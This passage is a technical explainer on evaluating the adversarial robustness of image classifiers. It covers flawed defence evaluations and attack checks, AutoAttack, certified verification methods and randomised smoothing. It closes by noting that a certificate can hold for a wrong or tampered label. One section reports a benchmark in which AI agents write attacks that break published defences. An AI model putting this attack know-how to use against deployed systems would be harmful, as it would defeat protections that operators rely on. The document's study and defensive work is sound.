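The final attack used the same optimiser, ε and averaging as the developers' adaptive attack, and differed only in its objective. The developers' objective rewarded high confidence, which is what the detector is designed to detect, so the detector could have rejected even the image with the highest loss. Tramèr and colleagues found this fault in several of the thirteen evaluations.

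Matching another image's scores is much harder if the network has had adversarial training, so Tramèr and colleagues left open how well the detector would work with such a network.

### If adversarial examples existed, would the test find them?

Uesato and colleagues recommend asking this question about an evaluation before looking at its results. It is often much easier to answer than whether the network has adversarial examples, because it only requires understanding how the attack searches.

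Uesato and colleagues examined a defence that had won a competition against more than 100 attacks designed without knowledge of it. The defence uses one network to clean each image before another classifies it. Its developers had tested it by making adversarial examples for the classifier alone, then passing them through both networks. Uesato and colleagues measured 75% accuracy under this test on ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 2/255.

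Such a test may fail to find adversarial examples, however long the attack runs, because the attack searches for images that fool the classifier without the cleaning. These may be quite different from the images that fool the two networks together. Both networks have usable gradients, so Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the combination, and accuracy fell to 0%.

Before running their experiments, they predicted that this test and those of several other defences would greatly overstate robustness, and that PGD would not do so for adversarial training. The results matched both predictions. The question helps identify bad tests, but it gives no estimate of how many adversarial examples a test has missed.

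### Checks on the attack

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues compiled a long list of checks for people who evaluate defences. Several of these checks test relationships that must hold if the attacks work properly. If a result violates one of these relationships, an attack is faulty, even if nobody has found a better one yet.

Giving an attack more steps should never make it weaker. If single-step FGSM fools more images than PGD, PGD probably has a bad step size or is getting stuck. The model's accuracy should eventually level off as the number of steps grows, so evaluators should double the number and check whether the attack improves. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a white-box attack normally needs fewer than 100 or 1,000 steps, depending on the settings, but an attack on one defence needed a million.

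Checking that an attack's success rate has levelled off cannot expose an attack that makes no progress at all. If the gradient is zero everywhere near the image, PGD stays where it started, and its success rate is the same after 10 steps as after 10,000. The success rate can therefore level off even though a stronger attack may find a nearby image that the model misclassifies.

An attack with no limit on the size of the change must always succeed, because it could replace the image with a picture of something else. If the classifier still labels some images correctly, the attack is not working. This happened in the developers' own tests of one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied. Its MNIST classifier still labelled some images correctly under attack at ε = 0.5, which is enough to turn any image grey.

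An attack that succeeds when its changes can be any size might still miss all the small changes that the robustness claim covers. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend plotting accuracy against ε, the largest change allowed. Accuracy must never rise as ε grows, and it should eventually reach zero. But a weak attack can also produce a smoothly falling curve that lies well above the accuracy under the strongest possible attack.

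A black-box attack should not beat a white-box attack, because anyone with white-box access can run the black-box attack too. If it does, the white-box attack is missing adversarial examples, usually because of gradient masking. The developers of thermometer encoding reported such a result. Their adversarially trained model had 80% accuracy under their white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another network. Athalye and colleagues later reduced its accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training gives without the encoding.

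The averages can look normal even when the black-box attack succeeds on images that the white-box attack missed, so evaluators should make this comparison image by image. The black-box attack must also be reasonably strong. The k-winners-take-all evaluation relied on transferred examples, and Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. If both attacks are weak, the white-box attack may still do better, and the check will find nothing wrong.

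Carlini, Athalye and colleagues describe their list as neither necessary nor sufficient. They expect that some useless defences would pass every check, and they note that some of the strongest, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, do not.

### Planting adversarial examples

A more direct way to test an attack is to run it on a network that is guaranteed to have adversarial examples. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a way to build such a network from the defended one.

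A typical classifier has many layers that turn an image into a list of features and a last layer that turns the features into class scores. Zimmermann and colleagues keep everything except the last layer, so the new network has most of the properties that might obstruct an attack. They then carry out these steps for each test image:

1. Draw 999 random points inside the perturbation set and label them, together with the original image, "0".
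2. Draw one point on the edge of the set and label it "1".
3. Train a new last layer to separate the two groups perfectly. If this is impossible, skip the image.
4. Run the developers' original attack on the new network and record whether it finds an allowed image that the network labels "1".

The point from step 2 is an adversarial example by construction. The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds this point or another adversarial example. An attack passes if it scores at least 0.95.

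Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to the evaluations of thirteen published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. Other researchers had already broken eleven of the defences. The original attacks failed the test for nine of those eleven and for both of the unbroken defences, which Zimmermann and colleagues then broke.

One of those two defences had a reported accuracy of 60.15%, but the attack behind that figure scored 0.04 on the test. The developers' code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues held these statistics constant and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack then scored 1.0, and the accuracy of the real defence dropped to 1% or less.

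The other was a detector with a reported accuracy of 99%. Its developers had tested it with an attack that did not account for the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this by planting examples that the detector would accept and, in a separate run with the attacker's goal reversed, examples that it would reject. An attack that does not account for the detector should do badly in at least one run. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and brought accuracy below 12%.

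The method missed two bad evaluations. In one, the attack worked, but the developers had set it to move each image away from the label the network predicted instead of the correct one. When the network had already mislabeled an image, the attack sometimes corrected the error. This mistake had no effect on the planted network, which labels every original image correctly. In the other evaluation, the test was too easy because even random guessing found a planted example more than 75% of the time.

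Evaluators have to set the test's difficulty by hand. Zimmermann and colleagues start with a very hard test and make it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds. A high score therefore means little unless the attack also does much better than random guessing at the same setting. If the test is too hard, an attack may fail it and still work well on the real defence. Four of the later attacks that greatly lowered the accuracy of real defences still failed the test, which may mean that even stronger attacks on those defences exist.

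A planted example may also be easier to find than the ones the original network has. Passing the test is therefore necessary for trusting an attack, as Zimmermann and colleagues present it, but does not prove that the attack found every adversarial example. All thirteen evaluations in their sample were flawed, so the study provides no direct evidence of how a sound evaluation of a robust network would do on the test.

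### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Many of the failures came from developers choosing and configuring their own attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced a standard replacement called AutoAttack. It combines two versions of PGD that use different losses, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and a random search that needs no gradients. AutoAttack uses the same settings for every network and data set, so developers cannot weaken it by choosing poor ones.

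An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. This matters when different attacks succeed on different images. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1 to 40 out of 100, and another succeeds on images 31 to 70. Accuracy is 60% under either attack alone but 30% when both count.

Croce and Hein also found networks on which some of the four attacks failed badly, although at least one always worked well. For example, a defence that Zimmermann and colleagues studied kept 32.32% accuracy under its developers' PGD attack, 8.16% under an improved version of PGD from AutoAttack, and 0.71% under the attack that seeks the smallest change.

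AutoAttack made results comparable. The leaderboard described in *RobustBench* (2020) applies it to every model and had more than 120 entries by late 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Bunzel calls it the most widely used standard benchmark of adversarial robustness. In Bunzel's comparison of July 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model kept 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, about 30 percentage points more than the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept under a 20-step attack in 2017. AutoAttack is the more demanding of the two attacks, which suggests that the progress is real.

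AutoAttack is still a list of four attacks that developers know in advance, so they can tune a defence to it. Trying many versions of a defence and publishing the one that scores highest may have the same effect, even if developers don't intend it. Suppose twenty versions of a network all have a true robust accuracy of 50%, and AutoAttack overestimates it by 0 to 3 percentage points, depending on the version. A developer who publishes the version with the highest score will report almost 53%, although that version is no more robust than the others.

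A fixed attack also cannot adapt to unusual components. For example, it isn't designed to get past a detector by matching the scores of an ordinary image. Zimmermann and colleagues found that attacks from AutoAttack's collection had broken two of their thirteen defences but still failed the planted-example test on them, probably because nobody had adapted the attacks to those defences.

RobustBench lists a model's AutoAttack accuracy alongside the lowest accuracy anyone has found for it, which can fall if someone designs a better attack. AutoAttack is most informative for ordinary adversarially trained networks, which have usable gradients and no detectors or random steps.

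### AI agents that break defences

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because every defence requires its own analysis. A fixed procedure such as AutoAttack therefore cannot replace adaptive attacks, but an AI agent can read about a defence, write an attack for it, and revise the attack if it fails. Anyone can easily check the result by running the defence on the altered images and counting its mistakes.

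In March 2025, Carlini, Rando and colleagues measured how well agents could do this. Their benchmark gives an agent a paper describing a defence and the code that implements it, and the agent has to produce adversarial images. The benchmark includes 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 that teachers wrote as course exercises, keeping the code as simple as possible.

The agent that did best on the exercises used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and succeeded on 75% of them, but on only 13% of the research implementations. Another agent did best on the research implementations, at 21%, and succeeded on 54% of the exercises. Much of the difficulty seems to have come from working with untidy code. Giving the agent the paper that explained how researchers had already broken a defence did not significantly improve its success rate.

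A successful attack in the benchmark does not always prove that the published defence is broken, because some implementations may be simplified or poorly configured. A failed attack is even weaker evidence that a defence is robust. The models available in late 2026 are much better programmers than those of early 2025, so the success rates probably greatly underestimate what agents can do now.

Passing a test could be more informative if attacks took less effort to run. Suppose that 10 out of 100 new defences are as robust as their developers believe. All 10 pass a weak test, but so do 72 of the other 90, so only 12% of the defences that pass are robust. If an agent can run a thorough adaptive attack on every defence, and only 4 or 5 of the other 90 survive it, the share rises to about 69%.

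A defence that passed an older test is now less trustworthy. It may have survived for years only because few people had time to study it, and attackers can now use AI agents to do so. Expert reviewers had missed the attack that Claude found on the signature scheme HAWK. If nobody has re-examined a defence, the absence of a known attack is even weaker evidence that it is secure.

Developers can still tune a defence to the test when they use an agent to attack it. A developer might repair the defence each time the agent breaks it, until the agent fails. This process favours versions whose remaining flaws this particular agent cannot find. Athalye and colleagues compare the last adaptive attack in an evaluation to the test set in ordinary machine learning, which developers should use only after they have finished the model. If the attack succeeds and they change the defence, they need a new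 attack designed for the new version. Even then, a later attacker may have a better agent or run it for longer.

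## How a proof covers every attack in the class

A certificate is a proof that no change in the perturbation set S alters a model's prediction on a given input. The proof bounds the model's output over all of S, which removes the need to search for individual attacks. If the bound shows that the correct label's score stays above every other score throughout S, every attack in the class fails.

A linear classifier is easy to certify, because one calculation gives its lowest possible score. Most neural networks contain a nonlinear step called a ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Different changes in S can switch different ReLUs on or off, so no single formula gives the worst change. Programs called verifiers instead calculate a lower bound, a number that the score cannot fall below. With ten labels, a proof needs a positive lower bound on the correct label's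 score minus each of the other nine scores.

### Robust, not robust or unknown

A verifier takes a network, an input and a perturbation set, and returns one of three answers:

- "Robust" means that it has found a proof.
- "Not robust" means that it has found an allowed change that alters the label. Anyone can check this by running the network on the changed input.
- "Unknown" means that it has found neither.

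A verifier is sound if everything it declares robust is robust, and complete if it recognises every robust case. Neither property alone makes a verifier useful, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "robust" is complete. Security guarantees depend on soundness. A sound but incomplete verifier misses some robust cases, but every case it certifies is robust, provided that its arithmetic is correct.

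An attack such as PGD can only return "not robust" or "unknown", however long it runs. Verifiers often start with one because looking for a proof is pointless if an adversarial example is easy to find. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that runs PGD, then tries to prove a bound, and returns "unknown" if both fail.

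Complete verifiers can also return "unknown" in practice, because they run with a time limit.

### Interval bounds by hand

The simplest way to bound a network's output is interval bound propagation (IBP), which calculates the lowest and highest value that each part of the network could take, layer by layer. Suppose a small network receives two pixels, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, and computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5), y = h₂ − h₁ + 0.25.

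A positive y means "cat", which is the correct label. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can choose any x₁ from 0.4 to 0.6 and any x₂ from 0.2 to 0.4. IBP then takes three steps:

1. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 and at most 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. It is never negative, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and h₁ lies between 0 and 0.4.
2. In the same way, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and so does h₂.
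3. The lowest y combines the lowest h₂ with the highest h₁, which gives 0.1 − 0.4 + 0.25 = −0.05.

The lower bound is negative, so the answer is "unknown". But the network is robust, because the true minimum of y is 0.15. h₁ reaches 0.4 only when the attacker sets x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, which makes h₂ 0.3. h₂ falls to 0.1 only when x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.2, which makes h₁ 0.2. In both cases, y is 0.15. IBP combines the worst values of h₁ and h₂, although no single input produces both.

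IBP is still sound because its final intervals contain every output that the network can produce within S, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. The intervals may also contain many outputs that the network cannot produce. In the example, the interval for y runs from −0.05 to 0.75, twice as wide as the true range of 0.15 to 0.55. If each of ten layers doubled the width in this way, the last interval would be 1,024 times as wide as the true range.

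### Bounds made of straight lines

A verifier can get a tighter bound by expressing each value as a formula in the original pixels instead of a pair of numbers. In the example, neither ReLU ever receives a negative input, so h₁ is exactly x₁ − x₂ and h₂ is exactly x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. Substituting these into y gives 2x₂ − 0.25, because the x₁ terms cancel, a cancellation that IBP cannot account for. The lowest value of y is therefore 2 × 0.2 − 0.25 = 0.15, so the verifier can now return "robust".

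If a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative, no single linear formula describes it, but straight lines can still bound it from above and below. Suppose ε is 0.16, so that x₁ runs from 0.34 to 0.66 and x₂ from 0.14 to 0.46. The input to the first ReLU, x₁ − x₂, now lies between −0.12 and 0.52. The straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph never falls below the graph, so

h₁ ≤ 0.8125 × (x₁ − x₂ + 0.12).

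For h₂ the verifier needs a lower bound, and it can use x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, because a ReLU's output is never less than its input. Together they give

y ≥ 0.1875x₁ + 1.8125x₂ − 0.3475,

whose lowest value in S is −0.03. The bound from intervals is −0.27, so the lines are far better, but the answer remains "unknown".

Other lines may give a better bound. For h₂, multiplying x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 by any number between 0 and 1 also gives a valid lower bound. The best multiplier here, 0.8125, raises the bound on y to about −0.026, which is still not good enough. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2026, uses gradients to improve its bounds in this way.

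### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each separately. At ε = 0.16, the verifier can split on whether x₁ − x₂ is negative.

If x₁ − x₂ is zero or more, h₁ equals it exactly. The lower bound on y becomes 2x₂ − 0.25, which is at least 0.03. If x₁ − x₂ is negative, h₁ is 0, and since h₂ cannot be negative, y is at least 0.25. Every allowed change falls into one of the two cases, and y is positive in both, so the network is robust.

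| Method | Lower bound on y at ε = 0.1 | Lower bound on y at ε = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.05 | −0.27 |
| Straight lines | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Straight lines and one split | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| True minimum | 0.15 | 0.03 |

At ε = 0.2, the correct answer is "not robust", because an attacker can set x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.1, which makes y equal −0.05.

A verifier can also split a pixel's range. At ε = 0.1, splitting the range of x₁ at 0.5 lets even IBP prove that y is at least 0.05 in each half.

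Splitting makes a verifier complete if it can continue until no ReLU is undecided, but each split can double the number of cases, and 30 undecided ReLUs have more than a billion combinations. Branch-and-bound usually examines far fewer because it drops a case as soon as the bound is positive. Still, De Palma notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) that exact verification is NP-complete and that its worst-case running time grows exponentially with network size.

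Another exact method is mixed-integer programming, which solves sets of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake applied it to neural networks in an early study published in 2019. Each undecided ReLU gets a variable a, which is 1 if the ReLU passes its input on and 0 if it blocks it. Writing z for x₁ − x₂, the constraints on h₁ at ε = 0.16 are

h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ z, h₁ ≤ 0.52a, h₁ ≤ z + 0.12(1 − a).

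Setting a = 1 forces h₁ to equal z, and setting a = 0 forces it to be 0. If a could be any fraction between 0 and 1, the constraints would give only the earlier straight-line bound. The problem is therefore hard only because a must be a whole number. α,β-CROWN still uses this formulation for smaller networks.

Exact answers take a lot of computation even for networks trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues report a test of six such networks on 10,000 images each, in which α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 cases, and those cases alone used more than 830 hours. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, spent 1,311 hours verifying the networks from one training method at ε = 2/255. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 hours without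 changing which networks came out best.

### A bracket around true robust accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and a verifier has proved robust. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy because other correctly classified inputs may be robust without a proof. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

On CIFAR-10, De Palma, Melis and colleagues used AutoAttack to measure an upper bound on robust accuracy and branch-and-bound to measure a lower bound. They trained networks with the same seven-layer design to be easy to verify.

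| Study | ε | Unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma | 2/255 | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% | 6.19 points |
| Melis and colleagues | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 points |
| De Palma | 8/255 | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% | 1.35 points |
| Melis and colleagues | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 points |

In the last row, the true robust accuracy on the test images is between 35.84% and 36.69%. The proof guarantees at least 35.84% against any attack that stays within 8/255, including future ones. AutoAttack already reduces accuracy to 36.69%, so no better proof can establish a higher figure. The narrow gap also shows that AutoAttack came close to the best possible result on this network.

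The gap is far wider for networks with ordinary adversarial training. De Palma trained one with the same seven-layer design, and it kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255, more than any network in the table. But with up to ten minutes per image, the verifier could certify only six of the first 500 test images (1.2%). At 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 41.62%, and the verifier certified none of the 500. When Melis and colleagues tested their own adversarially trained networks, the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

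A network with certified accuracy near zero can still be robust. The adversarially trained network may well be more robust than the certified ones, since it did better under the same strong attack. But its true robust accuracy at 2/255 could be anywhere between about 1% and 73%, and the only evidence that it is near the top of that range is that attacks failed to push it lower.

The 75.28% accuracy of the best model on the RobustBench leaderboard, measured under AutoAttack at 8/255, is therefore not directly comparable to another network's certified accuracy of 35.84%. A better attack may lower the first figure, but the certified figure can only stay the same or rise. Anyone who needs a guarantee against every attack in the class has to accept a much lower accuracy figure.

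A complete verifier can produce both a lower and an upper bound on robust accuracy by itself, because it finds adversarial examples as well as proofs. One of the six networks that Ladner and colleagues describe had a certified accuracy of 66.04% at 2/255, and the verifier ran out of time on another 6.58% of images, so the network's true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%. A wider version of the same network had a certified accuracy of 60.28% with 14.33% undecided, so its range is 60.28% to 74.61%. The narrower network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wider one may be more robust, and only more computation or a better verifier could show which is. If the verifier finished on every image, as exact methods such as mixed-integer programming do when they have enough time, the two bounds would be equal.

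These figures are proven only for the test images. Researchers often tune their training settings on those same images, which makes performance on new images look better than it is. Kaulen and colleagues repeated the tuning on images taken from the training set, and the results on the test set were always worse. The proofs for individual test images remain valid, but the certified share of future images is likely to be lower than the published figure.

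### Why certified training lowers ordinary accuracy

Certified training includes the verifier's bounds in the training loss, so that the network becomes easier to verify. Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas certified training with interval bound propagation (IBP) minimises an upper bound calculated from the network's output intervals.

However, this loss also penalises outputs that the network can never produce. In the small example, IBP gives a minimum of −0.05 because it combines values of h₁ and h₂ that never occur together. A network that computed 2 × ReLU(x₂) − 0.25 would give the same y as the example network for every allowed change at ε = 0.1, and IBP would correctly find a minimum of 0.15. Training on intervals therefore favours networks whose intervals stay tight, even if the original network was already robust. Many useful image features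 depend on differences between pixels, and later layers combine those differences in ways that make intervals grow. Keeping the intervals small limits how the network can use these features, which lowers its accuracy on ordinary images.

One of De Palma's certified networks, trained against attacks of size 2/255, classified 81.55% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 88.23% for an adversarially trained network of the same design. At 8/255, the figures were 55.13% and 78.16%. Both networks in each pair were trained against attacks of the same size, so most of the difference is probably accuracy lost by making robustness provable, in addition to any lost to robustness itself.

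Recent methods reduce this cost by mixing both losses. The method known as MTL-IBP trains on

(1 − α) × (loss under PGD) + α × (loss from IBP),

where α is between 0 and 1. (This α has nothing to do with the one in α,β-CROWN.) A small α allows the network to use intervals that are too wide for IBP to prove much, and branch-and-bound closes the gap after training. The figures that Melis and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 show how much this helps.

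| Training | Unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD only | 88.67% | about 0% |
| IBP only | 67.49% | 55.99% |
| PGD and IBP (MTL-IBP) | 78.82% | 64.41% |
| IBP and a robust teacher | 79.21% | 65.08% |

The last row is their own method, which trains a student network on attacked images to reproduce the probabilities that an adversarially trained teacher gives for the unaltered ones. The IBP loss keeps the student easy to verify. De Palma's method also uses a robust teacher, but the student copies the teacher's internal features instead of its probabilities. When Melis and colleagues compared the two approaches directly, copying features gave higher accuracy on unaltered images and copying probabilities gave higher certified accuracy.

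Accuracy and provability still conflict. Melis and colleagues tried several values of α on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Each reduction in α raised accuracy on unaltered images. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but below a certain value of α the network became much harder to verify.

Oddly, training with tighter bounds than IBP usually gives worse results. Melis and colleagues cite an explanation by Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and therefore harder to minimise. Verifiers use tight bounds after training, when the network is no longer being adjusted.

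For ReLU networks, progress in certified accuracy at 8/255 has almost stopped. IBP alone, introduced in 2018, reaches 35.28%, and the best newer method for these networks in the comparison by Melis and colleagues reaches 35.84%. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned four methods in the same way, the oldest was still among the best for some trade-offs between certified accuracy and accuracy on unaltered images.

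SortNet, a different network design, does better at ε = 8/255. It limits how fast its scores can change, so that moving every pixel by up to ε moves each score by at most ε. The gap between two scores can then shrink by at most 2ε, so if the top score leads every other by more than 16/255, no change of up to 8/255 per pixel can alter the prediction. SortNet's certified accuracy at this size is 40.39%, and its accuracy on unaltered images is 54.84%. At 2/255, however, its certified accuracy is 56.94%, well below that of the mixed methods.

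### The size of network that verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP 2026 tested thirteen verifiers on the same cases, using rented computers of equal cost. Each case consisted of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. The main track had 3,373 cases, including some on aircraft controllers, power grids and image classifiers. α,β-CROWN settled about 94% of them, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

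These are the results of α,β-CROWN on five of the benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Two CIFAR-100 networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| One TinyImageNet network | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
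| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verification of the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster. In the original tests, some cases took days and others never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 cases within a limit of about two minutes per case. The networks have only 300 neurons and five inputs, but they are still too hard for straight-line bounds without splitting. SuperSimple, which does not split, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

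VGGNet16 is a full-sized image classifier, but its 138 million parameters make the result look more impressive than it is. In some of the 18 cases, the attacker can change only one pixel, while in others the attacker can change all 150,528 input values. Changing one pixel leaves far fewer ReLUs undecided than changing the whole image, so the number of parameters alone is a poor measure of how difficult a proof is.

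The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters, yet α,β-CROWN could not settle 77 of their 200 cases, even though the attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear steps than a typical ReLU network, which makes their outputs harder to bound. The benchmark's designers had also simplified these two transformers to make verification feasible, and the simplified networks classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

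Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but the benchmark would rarely expose a false proof because its designers had removed images for which PGD found an adversarial example. On other benchmarks, the competition counted ten of ACT's answers as incorrect. The designers had also removed cases that a simple verifier could prove from the transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks. The shares in the table therefore describe how verifiers perform on difficult cases, not how robust the networks are.

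### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify networks that are too large or complicated for the methods above, because it uses only their outputs. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that it works with almost any network design or training method. The method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for each pixel.

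Let pA be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most common label, A, and pB the probability of the runner-up, B. The majority label is then certain to stay the same for every change with an ℓ2 size below

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of that point, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

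The guarantee holds because the attacker can change the noisy copies only slightly. Adding δ to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. When δ is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily. The network treats a given noisy image the same way whichever cloud it came from, so the vote can change only as much as the two clouds differ.

The worst possible network has a flat boundary between A and B, with all the B answers on the side the attacker moves the image towards. For 90% of the original cloud to be on the A side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, or 0.64 when σ is 0.5. Moving the image by 0.64 puts the centre on the boundary and makes the vote a tie. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, shows that no other arrangement of the answers reduces A's share of the vote faster.

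| ℓ2 size of the change | Smallest possible share of votes for A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 78% |
| 0.50 | 61% |
| 0.64 | 50% |

The argument does not depend on how the attacker finds δ. An attacker with the network's parameters and unlimited computing power can still only move the cloud. However, the guarantee applies to the voting system, and the network itself may still be easy to fool on a single image without noise.

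An ℓ2 certificate also covers some ℓ∞ attacks. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 size of about 0.43, so a radius of 0.64 covers every attack that changes each value by at most 2/255. At 8/255, the ℓ2 size can reach 1.74, so covering every attack would require a much larger radius.

### Sampling error and the choice of noise

Nobody can calculate pA and pB exactly for a large network, so the evaluator estimates them from a sample of noisy copies. To be cautious, the evaluator uses a low estimate of pA and a high estimate of pB in the formula. If 900 of 1,000 copies get label A and the evaluator wants 99.9% confidence, the low estimate of pA is about 0.87, and the radius falls from 0.64 to about 0.56. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies get label A, the radius is about 0.63.

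At this confidence level, an unlucky sample will produce too large a radius at most once in 1,000 times. Among 10,000 certified images, at most about ten certificates would be wrong on average. This guarantee is weaker than the one IBP or branch-and-bound gives, but its uncertainty comes only from the evaluator's random noise and not, as in an attack test, from whether anyone has thought of the best attack. The evaluator chooses the error rate in advance and can reduce it by drawing more samples.

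The sample size also limits the radius that smoothing can certify. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the low estimate of pA at 99.9% confidence is about 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 0.95 with σ = 0.25, or 1.9 with σ = 0.5.

More noise allows larger certificates but makes images harder to classify. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares two noise levels for ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10. The table shows certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius, where a radius of 0 means the attacker changes nothing.

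| σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75.3% | 60.2% | 43.4% | 26.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 65.2% | 54.1% | 41.3% | 32.4% | 23.2% | 9.34% | 0% |

The limits of 0.95 and 1.9 would explain why certified accuracy is zero at radius 1.00 for the lower noise level and at radius 2.00 for the higher one. The best σ depends on the threat model. An operator who expects changes of up to 0.25 would choose σ = 0.25, which certifies six percentage points more of the images at that radius. Protection against changes of 1.00 requires the higher noise level.

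Smoothing also makes the system slower, because every prediction requires many runs of the network. The runs are independent, so many processors can share them, but an operator may still want to use far fewer copies for everyday predictions than for certificates. The vote can then pick the wrong label. The formula guarantees only that label A would win if the system could count infinitely many copies. Near the edge of the certified radius, A may have only slightly more than half the votes, so a sample of 100 copies could easily favour B. The system can avoid this error by declining to answer when the vote is too close, but an attacker may then be able to make it decline.

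## What a proof about a network leaves out in use

A certificate guarantees that a label stays constant. An operator who relies on it in a running system also has to assume that the label is right and that the network and the verifier compute what they should.

### A constant label can be wrong

When evaluators calculate certified accuracy, they check separately that each label is correct. They can do so because they know the true labels of the test images.

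Cullen and colleagues use a classifier that ignores its input to illustrate the difference between a constant label and a correct one. The classifier gives one fixed label 75% of the time. If it gives a second label the other 25% of the time, randomised smoothing with σ = 0.5 certifies every image at an ℓ2 radius of about 0.34. The certificates are valid because the majority label never changes, but with ten equally common classes, the classifier is right only 10% of the time.

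Some inputs that trained networks mislabel also receive certificates. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports certification results on complete test sets, including HIGGS, a two-class particle-physics data set with 500,000 test cases.

| Data set | Certified | Certified and correct | Share of certificates with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
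| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.40% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 35.95% | 22% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 62.69% | 24% |

Nobody had attacked these inputs. On HIGGS, the network simply made about 101,000 mistakes that no small change could correct.

### Certificates for attacked images

An evaluator starts from a clean image and asks what an attacker could do to it, but a deployed system receives an image that an attacker may already have changed. Cullen and colleagues point out that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label. If the received image is adversarial, that nearest input may be the original image, and the certificate applies to the wrong label. A certificate therefore does not show whether someone has tampered with the image.

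The three-pixel classifier with the score 2a − b + 0.5c shows how this happens. The original image, (0.4, 0.1, 0.2), is a cat. In each row below, the attacker makes the worst change within a different limit. The radius is the largest ℓ∞ change to the received image that is certain to leave its label the same. The last column describes a system that is given the attacker's limit and accepts a label only if the radius exceeds that limit.

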